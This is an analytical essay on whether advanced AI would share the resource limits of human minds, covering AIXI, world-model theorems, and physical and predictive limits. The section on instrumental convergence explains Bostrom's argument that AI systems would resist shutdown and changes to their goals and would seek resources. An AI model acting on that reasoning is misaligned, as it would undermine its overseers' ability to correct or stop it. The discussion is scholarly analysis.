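# Must an advanced goal-directed AI share the limits of human minds?

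## The claim and the argument for it

According to the argument from goal achieving, even an AI far more capable than any human would share important features with present-day agents, including some of their limits. The reasoning is that achieving goals is the same kind of work for any agent, whether a person, a company or a machine, and that every real agent has to do this work with limited time, memory, information and energy. The argument is relevant to forecasts of AI's long-term effects because some of those forecasts are based on a very different idea of such an AI.

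On that different idea, an advanced AI is an optimiser with no practical limits. If someone asked it for a power station, it would consider every possible design, foresee the consequences of each, pick the best and carry out the plan, always acting on a single set of goals and beliefs. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as treating intelligent systems as reward maximisers, which is close to this idea. People often add the analogy that the AI would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, and that people would have as little hope of understanding its actions as a chimpanzee has of understanding politics. The writer Magnus Vinding (2020) describes and rejects that analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*.

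On the rival view, a powerful agent still has to ration its resources, simplify and delegate. Asked for the same power station, it cannot simulate every design, so it works from a rough model of the turbine and refines the model only where a mistake would be serious. It hands the foundations to other systems and then has to spend time checking their work, while other jobs compete for the same hardware. The AI researcher Pei Wang describes such agents in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He writes that an agent with too little knowledge and too few resources only ever achieves a goal in part, and that several goals pull on it at any moment, so its course is the "resultant force" of them all.

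No machine is infinite, so few people would defend the unlimited optimiser as a literal description of an advanced AI. The disagreement is over whether it is a good approximation. Physicists ignore friction when they study a puck on ice, and they get good answers. A forecaster could ignore an AI's limits in the same way if they were so high that they hardly affected anything people care about.

### Goals, cognition and everything else

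A goal-directed system picks its actions because they tend to bring about some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. A thermostat only just meets this broad definition, and whether it really has a goal is an old puzzle. In *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Matuschak summarises an answer that Sutton, a computer scientist, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On this view, having a goal depends partly on the observer. The argument depends little on the thermostat case, though, because it concerns agents that pursue many different goals in changing surroundings, and their behaviour would be hard to understand without talking about goals.

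Matuschak's notes also include a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who called intelligence the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals in the world. That ability presumably has other parts too, so this report uses two terms. Cognitive ability is what an agent can do by processing information alone, such as reasoning, predicting and remembering. Goal-achieving ability is how well an agent brings about a wide range of outcomes, counting its tools, resources and helpers.

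This distinction is central to Vinding's writing on the subject. His main illustration, from *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (a reply to the researcher Lukas Gloor), is a world in which everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, the energy supply would be the same, and engines would still turn the same share of their fuel into motion. Vinding grants that cleverer people might improve the machines more quickly, but he puts the efficiency of most machines and energy technology at 15 to 40 percent of the physical maximum. An engine at 40 percent could double its efficiency only once, and an engine at 15 percent only twice, however intelligent its designers were.

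Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. Vinding answers that someone with a competent head but no arms or legs would not escape from a lion, and could only regret lacking the tools to do so.

A reasonable objection comes up in the conversation between Gloor and Tobias Baumann to which Vinding was responding. Tools increase how far an agent can get by being cleverer than its competitors, so a cognitive advantage may count for more in a society full of tools. Vinding replies that cognitive abilities are themselves tools, and that the various tools shape one another without any single one controlling the rest. For example, better materials can lead to more energy, which leads to better knowledge and then to better materials again. This seems right, but it only partly answers the objection. The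 IQ example shows that a jump in cognitive ability does not immediately produce an equal jump in the ability to achieve goals. A definition can't settle how quickly one would lead to the other, because that depends on factories, energy and markets, which Vinding's economic argument addresses.

### Superintelligence and its mathematical ideal

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its standard term. It defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition covers only cognitive performance, so the claim that a superintelligence could reshape the world needs a further argument.

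The definition also requires less than many readers assume. Vinding's *Consciousness: Orthogonal or Crucial?* quotes an earlier version in which Bostrom leaves open how the system is built. It could be one digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers, or even cultured brain tissue. That version doesn't require unlimited resources or a single mind. A system could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and still have to budget, simplify and delegate. Critics of the unlimited optimiser are therefore criticising assumptions that people add to the definition.

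For an exact version of the unlimited optimiser one has to go to mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for a concept of intelligence that would apply to every kind of system, without tying it to particular senses, environments or goals. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

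- $\pi$ is the agent, in the form of a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations, along with a number, the reward, that tracks how well the agent is doing at its task.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate.
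- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment receives in the sum. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program counts for 1,024 times less than one that needs a 10-bit program.
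- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

The reward defines the goal in each environment. Playing chess is one environment with one reward rule, keeping a room warm is another, and the sum includes all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, among others, describes the score as average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.

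The formula has no term for the computing resources an agent needs to follow its rule. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a microsecond per choice and the other needs more time than the age of the universe. The score is also a single number, so it ranks all agents on one scale, however different their strengths are.

Hutter's agent AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more probability. As observations arrive, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible way of acting over the rest of its planning period, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability, and takes the first action of the best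 one. It repeats this after each new observation. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its calculation already includes any later reward that exploring is likely to bring.

No computer can run this procedure. AIXI requires the outputs of infinitely many programs, but some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify all of them (the halting problem). Approximations exist and improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

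AIXI is thus an exact version of the unlimited optimiser, with unlimited computation, one body of beliefs, one quantity to maximise and one chooser. It still starts out ignorant of which world it is in and can find out only by acting and watching, so a specialist that already suits a particular environment may beat it there. AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no agent has a higher weighted average performance over all environments. In the original theory, AIXI is incomputable and so does not appear in its own list of possible environments. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or reason about a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues with a 2025 extension that deals with both problems.

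Genewein and colleagues use AIXI, an unlimited optimiser, as an upper bound and do not predict that anyone will build it. They write that an artificial superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Although they work on the mathematics of unlimited optimisers, they agree with critics of the idea that no real machine will be one, but they still expect large gains.

### Four readings of "resembles in its limits"

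The claim that an advanced AI would have limits like those of present-day agents can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

*The AI has some limits.* This is trivially true, since no machine can send a signal faster than light or decide for every program whether it will halt. Genewein and colleagues list several such barriers but acknowledge that they are of little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. AIXI has limits too, as we have just seen, so this reading does not distinguish the unlimited optimiser from the agent that has to budget its resources.

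*The AI has the same kinds of limits.* The claim here is that the machine would run short of the same things as people and organisations, such as time to think, memory and information about what others will do. A planner that looks forty moves ahead instead of four still has to stop somewhere, and it can miss what happens on move forty-one. Read this way, the claim has real content, because AIXI never has to cut its calculation short, but it has to be made separately for each limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that one can copy a digital system with its memories, halt it and restart it later, or move it to better hardware, and that present language models can take in several books within seconds. Some of the limits that constrain people most, such as death and a tiny working memory, might barely affect such a system.

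*The AI is organised in similar ways because of its limits.* An agent that cannot plan everything at once might have to work through subgoals, which are intermediate outcomes it pursues because they help it reach further ones. It might also need a simplified world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, and it might have to divide labour among its parts. If this is true, people can use what they know about minds and institutions to learn something about machines that do not exist yet. This claim is much stronger than the previous one, because two agents can share a limit and cope with it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, in patterns unlike the human ones. An AI with such an unfamiliar mix of abilities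 could still be organised in a familiar way, but the mix is a reason to be slower to infer that it is.

*The AI's abilities stop near human ones.* This does not follow from any of the others. A household and a national treasury both have to budget, but the treasury has far more to spend. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would still be finite. Finite machines have already surpassed human experts at some tasks. For example, the same report cites an AI-constructed proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a famous problem that had resisted mathematicians for decades.

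In some fields, the best humans may be close to the limit of possible performance. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would have a rating of around 3,600, compared with 2,882 for the best human rating on record and roughly 300 for a beginner. On those figures, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, although a player rated 700 points below an opponent would still win only about 1.5 percent of the time. But we have to study chess to learn how close the limit is, because we can't infer it from the fact that chess players are finite.

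A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates capability amplification, where a system works faster, remembers more, never tires and runs in many copies, from architectural transcendence, a form of thought that could do things humans could not do even with unlimited time. The post argues that talk of superintelligence describes amplification but suggests transcendence. This may well be fair, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If a human team would need ten thousand years to work out a plan, then for practical purposes the team cannot make that plan, and a machine that makes it in a week has an ability that humans lack.

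### The premises

With the trivial reading and the ceiling set aside, the argument from goal achieving is an argument for shared kinds of limits and for similar organisation. It can be put in four steps:

1. Achieving varied goals requires certain internal work, such as predicting the results of actions and choosing between goals that conflict.
2. Every real agent does this work with finite means.
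3. Finite means leave few workable designs, so advanced agents share features and limits with the agents that already exist.
4. Predictions that assume an unbounded or unitary intelligence are therefore mistaken.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several authors, who do not all accept every step. There are three main sources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in a 1985 essay that intelligent aliens would think in ways people could understand. The second source is Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, new edition 2024). Francis Heylighen argued in 2026 from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to an action. Parts of the argument have other precedents. McCarthy wrote in 1988 that the methods for achieving goals depend on the problem and are similar whether the solver is a human, a Martian or a computer program. Bogdan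 argued in *Grounds for Cognition* (1994) that goal-guided behaviour shapes the mind, a philosophical claim related to premise 1.

Premise 2 is almost undeniable. Premise 1 is plausible if the goals are varied enough, though much depends on how specific the list of internal work is. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If finite means allowed thousands of very different workable designs, an advanced AI could satisfy premises 1 and 2 and still be organised unlike anything anyone has seen.

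The conclusion also targets two assumptions that need separate treatment. Premise 2 is enough to refute the assumption that an AI would be literally unbounded. But a forecaster can claim instead that it would be "near enough to unbounded on the tasks that matter", and then the size of the limits becomes important, which none of the premises covers. A finite agent can coherently have one consistent goal, as a chess program roughly does, so refuting the assumption of a unitary intelligence would also require showing that finite agents tend to split into parts with different aims or beliefs as they grow. Even then, "unsupported" would be safer than "mistaken" in premise 4, because a prediction that rests on a false assumption can still come true for other reasons.

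Of this argument, Vinding certainly holds something like premise 1, but he thinks the work of achieving goals goes on largely outside the head. By his own account, his short book drops the word "intelligence" early on and examines the ability to achieve goals instead. In the response to Baumann and Gloor, he writes that this ability is the product of a large set of tools, among which the human brain is necessary but, for almost all purposes, insufficient. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he applies this to companies, using an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam: Intel designs its next chips on computers that contain its previous ones, so it has been a self-improving "super goal achiever" for decades, and its growth has slowed with size.

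Vinding can also accept premise 2, but he is further from premise 3. Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* argues that advanced goal-driven agents want efficient means, so they keep improving their technology until they reach physical limits, and civilisations with different origins may end up with similar machines. This is convergence in computing power, materials and speed of travel. It leaves open how a mind must be organised internally, and for that step the argument relies much more on Minsky than on Vinding. Vinding comes closest to the argument in its conclusion, since he rejects a single scale of intelligence and doubts that one system will suddenly become far more capable than all others, but he reaches these views mainly through economics.

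Vinding makes one claim about the internal nature of a superintelligence on separate grounds, which is that anything meeting Bostrom's definition must be conscious, as humans are. In the excerpt on consciousness, he argues that an unconscious system would not know what suffering is like, so it could not judge ethical questions about suffering or contribute observations to the science of mind, and therefore could not outdo the best humans in practically every field. This argument depends on what certain tasks involve rather than on scarcity, so someone who thinks an unconscious system could reason well about ethics can reject it and still accept all four premises.

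Every version of the argument assumes that people can say something reliable about minds much more capable than their own. The chimpanzee analogy implies that they can't. Vinding answers that the step from having no symbolic language to having one that includes physics and mathematics can happen only once, and that humans have already taken it. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. He also quotes Naam on a computer the size of a solar system. People can still calculate how much it could compute and how long its signals would take to reach another star, and they can expect different processes inside it to compete, because its resources would be vast but finite.

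I think this reply succeeds for general features, which are the subject of premises 1 to 3, but not for particular actions. A chess amateur may know the rules and roughly how an engine searches, and still have no idea what it will play next.

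## What achieving goals requires of any agent

Premise 1 is that achieving varied goals requires certain internal work. Prediction has the best mathematical support on the list. Several theorems appear to show that an agent that can bring about many different outcomes must carry information about what its actions lead to, though the theorems differ a good deal in what they prove.

### The good regulator theorem

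Conant and Ashby (1970) offered the first well-known proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that responds to the state of another system, as a control tower responds to the aircraft around an airport. The regulator's response and the system's state together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measured variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes spread out.

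Suppose a regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B to the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could instead always give the response that leads to the more common outcome, which would make the outcomes less spread out. So an optimal regulator can vary its response to a given state only where this doesn't change the outcome. Without that variation, each state gets exactly one response, which makes the response a mathematical function of the state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system. They conceded that other regulators might do equally well, but called those "unnecessarily complex".

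Critics object mainly to the word "model", because a function can discard almost everything about its input. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle counts as a function of the hole's position even though it carries no information about the hole. Later versions of the theorem in control theory define a model more strictly, but Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets this definition, since its length tracks the height of the ground. For Thobani, a real model has to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

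The AI safety researcher John Wentworth also points out, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system, so it has nothing to work out. A regulator that merely copied its input would qualify as a model of the system.

Wentworth then describes conditions under which an optimal regulator does have to keep a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds, and the second determines which of many possible tasks it faces. Because it can't know the task in advance, it must store everything from the first round that might matter to any of them. Memory is scarce, so it stores nothing else. What it stores is equivalent to a list of the system's possible states with the correct probability of each, given the first round of information. This result fits the argument from goal achieving much better, because it depends on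 both the variety of tasks and the scarcity of memory. But it assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions and wastes no memory, and no real agent manages either.

### What an agent's choices reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that machines could behave intelligently by reacting to it without representing it. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind address the old dispute over this view in *General agents contain world models* (2025), assuming only that the agent is reasonably competent.

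The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the cleaning robot's goal has depth 3.

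Competence means satisfying a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

This must hold for every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$. The maximum is over all policies $\pi$ (rules for choosing actions), and $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

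The proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices between goals. Suppose a robot can press a lever that opens a door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number by watching the robot. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives. If the robot moves left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most $r$ times in the next ten presses. If it moves right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 2, an optimal robot goes right, because the door has about a 62 percent chance of opening more than twice. When $r$ is 3, it goes left, because the door has about a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. From this switch at 3, the observer estimates the probability as $(3 - 0.5)/10 = 0.25$. With a hundred presses, the robot would switch at 30, and the estimate would be 0.295.

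Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields a complete table of predictions, which is a world model. A less competent robot sometimes picks the worse alternative when the two are close, so its switching point gives a rougher estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

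For an event with probability 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 51 must encode the probability to within about 0.105. At depth 5,001, the allowed error shrinks to about 0.01. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, must encode the probability to within about 0.03 at that depth, so even pursuing long goals badly takes accurate knowledge. For an event with probability 0.001, however, the allowed error at depth 51 and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

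At depth 1 the formula gives no useful bound, and a second theorem shows that none is possible. An agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing how large the probabilities are. It needs to know which key is most likely to open a lock, but it will choose that key whether it works nine times in ten or once in a hundred.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and tested them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with the shallowest goals, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with the deepest goals. For the least experienced agents, deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably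 because the method can't recover knowledge that an agent lacks. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals as badly as possible, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

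*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes also proves a version for less general agents, which only have to handle goals with two alternatives.

The partial-observation result oddly covers even an agent that sees nothing useful. The goals concern the true state of the world, so such an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concern the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. The goals also have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Most goals of real agents have deadlines, so the result supports premise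 1 less than it seems to.

The original theorem is still the best evidence for the premise, and it also implies a limit. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can't generalise to long tasks in a domain if it has no feasible way to learn how the domain works. But they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to understand causes. An agent that knows two things change together can pursue new goals in a familiar world. It needs to know which one causes the other only when the world itself changes.

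### Goals that most agents would share

A better-known argument also starts from what achieving goals involves, but its conclusion is about what agents will try to get. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate outcomes because these help with almost any final goal.

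Bostrom imagines one AI that calculates digits of pi and another that makes as many paperclips as it can. Both would do better with more energy and materials, better technology and sharper reasoning. Both also have a reason to stay in operation, since they can't pursue their goals once switched off. They have a reason to stop anyone changing their final goals too, because if the second AI came to prefer making staples, for example, it would make fewer paperclips.

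This argument has the same form as the argument from goal achieving, and it makes advanced AI look more dangerous. If very different agents want the same things, an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could compete with people for resources or resist being turned off. Limits don't obviously reduce the danger, because a machine with finite hardware has a use for another data centre, while AIXI, with its infinite computation, does not. Heylighen disputes this argument, but anyone who infers from the demands of goal achieving that AI will be reassuringly familiar has to consider it too.

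Bostrom gives several exceptions to the thesis. The survival argument needs a final goal that extends into the future, so neither it nor the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that care only about the next step. Software that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy. An agent might even change its final goals on purpose, to make its promises credible or to save the storage used by a part of them that hardly ever matters. Bostrom also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no urge to file a tax return even though doing so helps with many of their aims.

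### Desires as well as beliefs

A world model alone doesn't make an agent do anything. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical account of action, on which beliefs are like a map and desires like destinations. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but can't supply one. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. They say the chess program AlphaZero desires only to arrange pieces on a board into a winning position. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it might try to persuade people to play.

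In their view, an agent can derive new desires only from those it already has, and a narrow desire can't yield a broader one. They conclude that a specialised AI can't turn itself into a general agent merely by getting better at its speciality. They accept that people could build a general agent, or that something like natural selection could produce one, but both are outside influences.

This also narrows the range of agents to which instrumental convergence applies. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer scores points when its character saves sheep and avoids a wolf, and he presents it as a case of a machine acquiring a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the computer has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, and wouldn't avoid a different predator. On their account, an agent has a general reason to survive only if its goal is already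 broad.

A reply on an online forum disputes both their terms and their conclusion. It objects to calling a system superintelligent at a single narrow goal, since a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would then qualify. The more serious objection is that their account can't explain how an AI gets its first desire. An untrained program has no desires. Training changes its internal settings until it pursues something, and if the training tasks are varied enough, the result may be a general agent. Whether that generality came from inside or outside the agent depends on whether the training process counts as part of it, which is an arbitrary choice.

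The reply seems right about how AI systems come to have goals, and language models are a good example. Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* how developers first train them to predict the next piece of text and then train them further, producing systems that can reason, use tools and solve problems interactively. The models began with a single narrow task, though the text covered almost everything. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the developers were the outside influence, but then their conclusion rules out very little. The reply doesn't refute their claim that a general agent needs broad goals as well as knowledge, and that claim belongs on premise 1's list.

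### Four test cases

A thermostat barely counts as a goal-directed system. Jebari and Lundborg don't credit it with any goal about the room, because sunlight on its thermometer will make it start the air conditioning even when the room is cool. Conant and Ashby call this kind of control primitive because it responds only after the temperature has gone wrong. They contrast it with a cow in an icy wind, whose skin senses the cold so early that its blood temperature rises without falling first.

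Whether the thermostat has a model depends on what counts as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it while regulation continues to succeed, and treats that list as the regulator's belief. The list can change when the internal state does, as a detective's does with each clue. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its list never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. By the same method, a thermostat that is either on or off has at most two lists, yet it achieves its one goal with almost none of the work described in premise 1.

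*A giant lookup table* that gives the best action for every goal and every possible history is a harder case for the premise. It would achieve as wide a range of goals as any agent could, and it would never predict or weigh anything. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to it, because an observer could pose the either-or goals and read the probabilities off its answers. So the table contains a world model in their sense, although it does none of the processing that people usually associate with having one.

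The table is impractically large. In an environment like the one in their experiment, with 20 states, 5 actions and up to 5 results per action, there can be almost two quadrillion different ten-step histories, and the table needs an entry for each history under every goal. Wentworth's condition that storage uses up resources excludes such a table. Premise 1 is therefore false if it covers every conceivable agent, and becomes plausible only together with premise 2, for agents that can't store every answer.

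*Natural selection* has produced eyes, wings and brains without predicting anything. Organisms with useful variations leave more descendants, and over many generations the results look designed. Still, it is doubtful that selection is a goal-directed system. It can't accept a loss now for a benefit a thousand generations later, so it resembles the agents that care only about the next step. People can give it a new goal only by changing which organisms reproduce, as breeders do. Natural selection shows that a process without a world model can achieve impressive results given billions of years and countless failures, but an agent that has to succeed at an unfamiliar task on the first attempt can't work this way.

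A chess engine like AlphaZero has several of the required parts. It uses the rules of chess to work out which positions its moves could lead to, and searches those for good ones. It also shows a form of instrumental convergence within the game, since it usually protects its queen although only checkmate counts. But it has only one goal, so it never has to choose between conflicting ones. If someone asked it to lose as quickly as possible, its model of the rules would still be accurate, but its trained evaluation of positions would mislead it. Strong performance at one goal can therefore require a very good model and hardly any machinery for managing many goals. Experiments on chess and Go systems are a better guide than this example to what such programs have learned.

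### How little a world model settles

Premise 1 is most secure for an agent that pursues many different goals over many steps and cannot store every answer. Such an agent needs a compact way to predict the effects of its actions, but having one is far from having a mind that people would recognise.

The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a table of numbers. For their test environment, it has 2,000 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and the researchers chose the list of states themselves. The table doesn't show what concepts the agent uses, how it remembers things or whether it thinks ahead. Minsky's list of the ingredients of problem solving, which includes subgoals and planning, goes well beyond what the theorem provides. Zhu adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment, and that different models can represent different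 parts at different levels of detail.

A taxi driver and a satellite navigation system can both find a route between almost any two addresses in a city. An observer who asked either for enough routes could reconstruct much of the street map. The driver remembers landmarks, bad junctions and last week's roadworks, while the device searches a network of junctions and travel times. They make different mistakes, and knowing that both have a map is little help in predicting them.

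## Which limits bind every agent

Premise 2 is that every real agent pursues its goals with finite means. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the argument from goal achieving works only if an advanced AI would run into such limits. A limit a billion times beyond present machines may never affect a decision. Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limitations of a superintelligence, some physical and the others concerning computation, prediction or information.

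| Limitation | What it restricts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the speed and energy cost of computing, and the amount of information that fits in a given space | Physical |
| Real time | How soon an experiment gives a result when no simulation can replace it | Physical |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter an agent can build, and how quickly | Physical |
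| Ignorance, observability and controllability | What an agent can find out, foresee and steer when its measurements are imperfect | Informational and predictive |
| Complexity theory | Which problems an agent can solve in a practical amount of time | Computational |
| Logic | Which questions any procedure can answer at all | Computational |

### Matter and energy

Physicists can put numbers on several of these limits. No signal travels faster than light, so distant parts of a large machine can't coordinate instantly. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information,

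$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a computer that draws a gigawatt could erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits per second. Present chips use thousands of times more energy than this for an elementary operation. Bremermann's limit on computing speed, roughly $10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of matter, is much further away. The Bekenstein bound, which caps the information in a region of given size and energy, is similarly remote.

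The limits on building things are closer. An agent with finite space and energy can't arrange matter in every logically possible way, and the arrangements it can produce take time. A perfect bridge design doesn't make the concrete set faster, although a better chemist might find a mix that sets faster.

### What an agent can observe

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues from physics that any real agent has finite memory, a finite rate of computation and a finite channel to its surroundings. Such an agent therefore can't hold a full copy of the world. It also can't count on seeing exactly the same thing twice, which makes it hard to learn from experience.

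A camera that takes black-and-white pictures of only 10 by 10 pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different patterns, or about $10^{30}$. If every pattern were equally likely, the camera would have to take roughly $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ pictures for a 50% chance of a repeat. At ten pictures a second, that would take about four million years. Real scenes are much more regular than this, but exact repeats are still rare. An agent that wants to learn what usually follows from an action therefore has to treat many different observations as the same, which means throwing information away.

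More computing power doesn't make up for missing information. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computation, has to find out which world it is in. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that statistics can reveal rough patterns in where and when crimes happen, but nobody has reliable data on the passing feelings and circumstances that lead a particular person to commit a particular crime. He concludes that no system could predict the act, however intelligent. That is probably right, but an AI with access to everyone's phone would have much more of the relevant data than a police department, so this limit depends partly on the agent's sensors.

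### Small errors that grow

Even very good measurements may not be enough for a long-range prediction. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. This happens even under a simple rule that involves no chance. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 1.2 becomes 0.2. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.3001, it gives 0.6002, 0.2004, 0.4008 and 0.8016. The gap doubles at each of the first eleven steps. After the twelfth, the sequences are at 0.8 and about 0.21, so the first is no longer any use for predicting the second.

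Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses the standard formula for how far ahead an agent can predict such a system:

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the initial measurement, $\delta$ is the largest error the agent can tolerate, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the agent's forecast surprisingly little.

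Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Measurements a million times as precise would extend it by about twenty days. Extending it by two months would require measurements about $10^{18}$ times as precise. A more intelligent forecaster could build better instruments and a better model of the atmosphere, but each improvement would add only a few days.

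An agent often doesn't need a long-range prediction. A cyclist couldn't say where an unsteered bicycle would be in a minute, but stays upright by constantly making small corrections. Large-scale quantities can also be predictable when the details aren't. Li points out that we can use thermodynamics to predict how a gas expands without tracking any of its particles. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on exact details far in the future, but a much smaller one to an agent that can keep watching and adjusting. This gives some support to the argument from goal achieving, because people and organisations also cope with uncertainty by acting in short steps and revising their plans.

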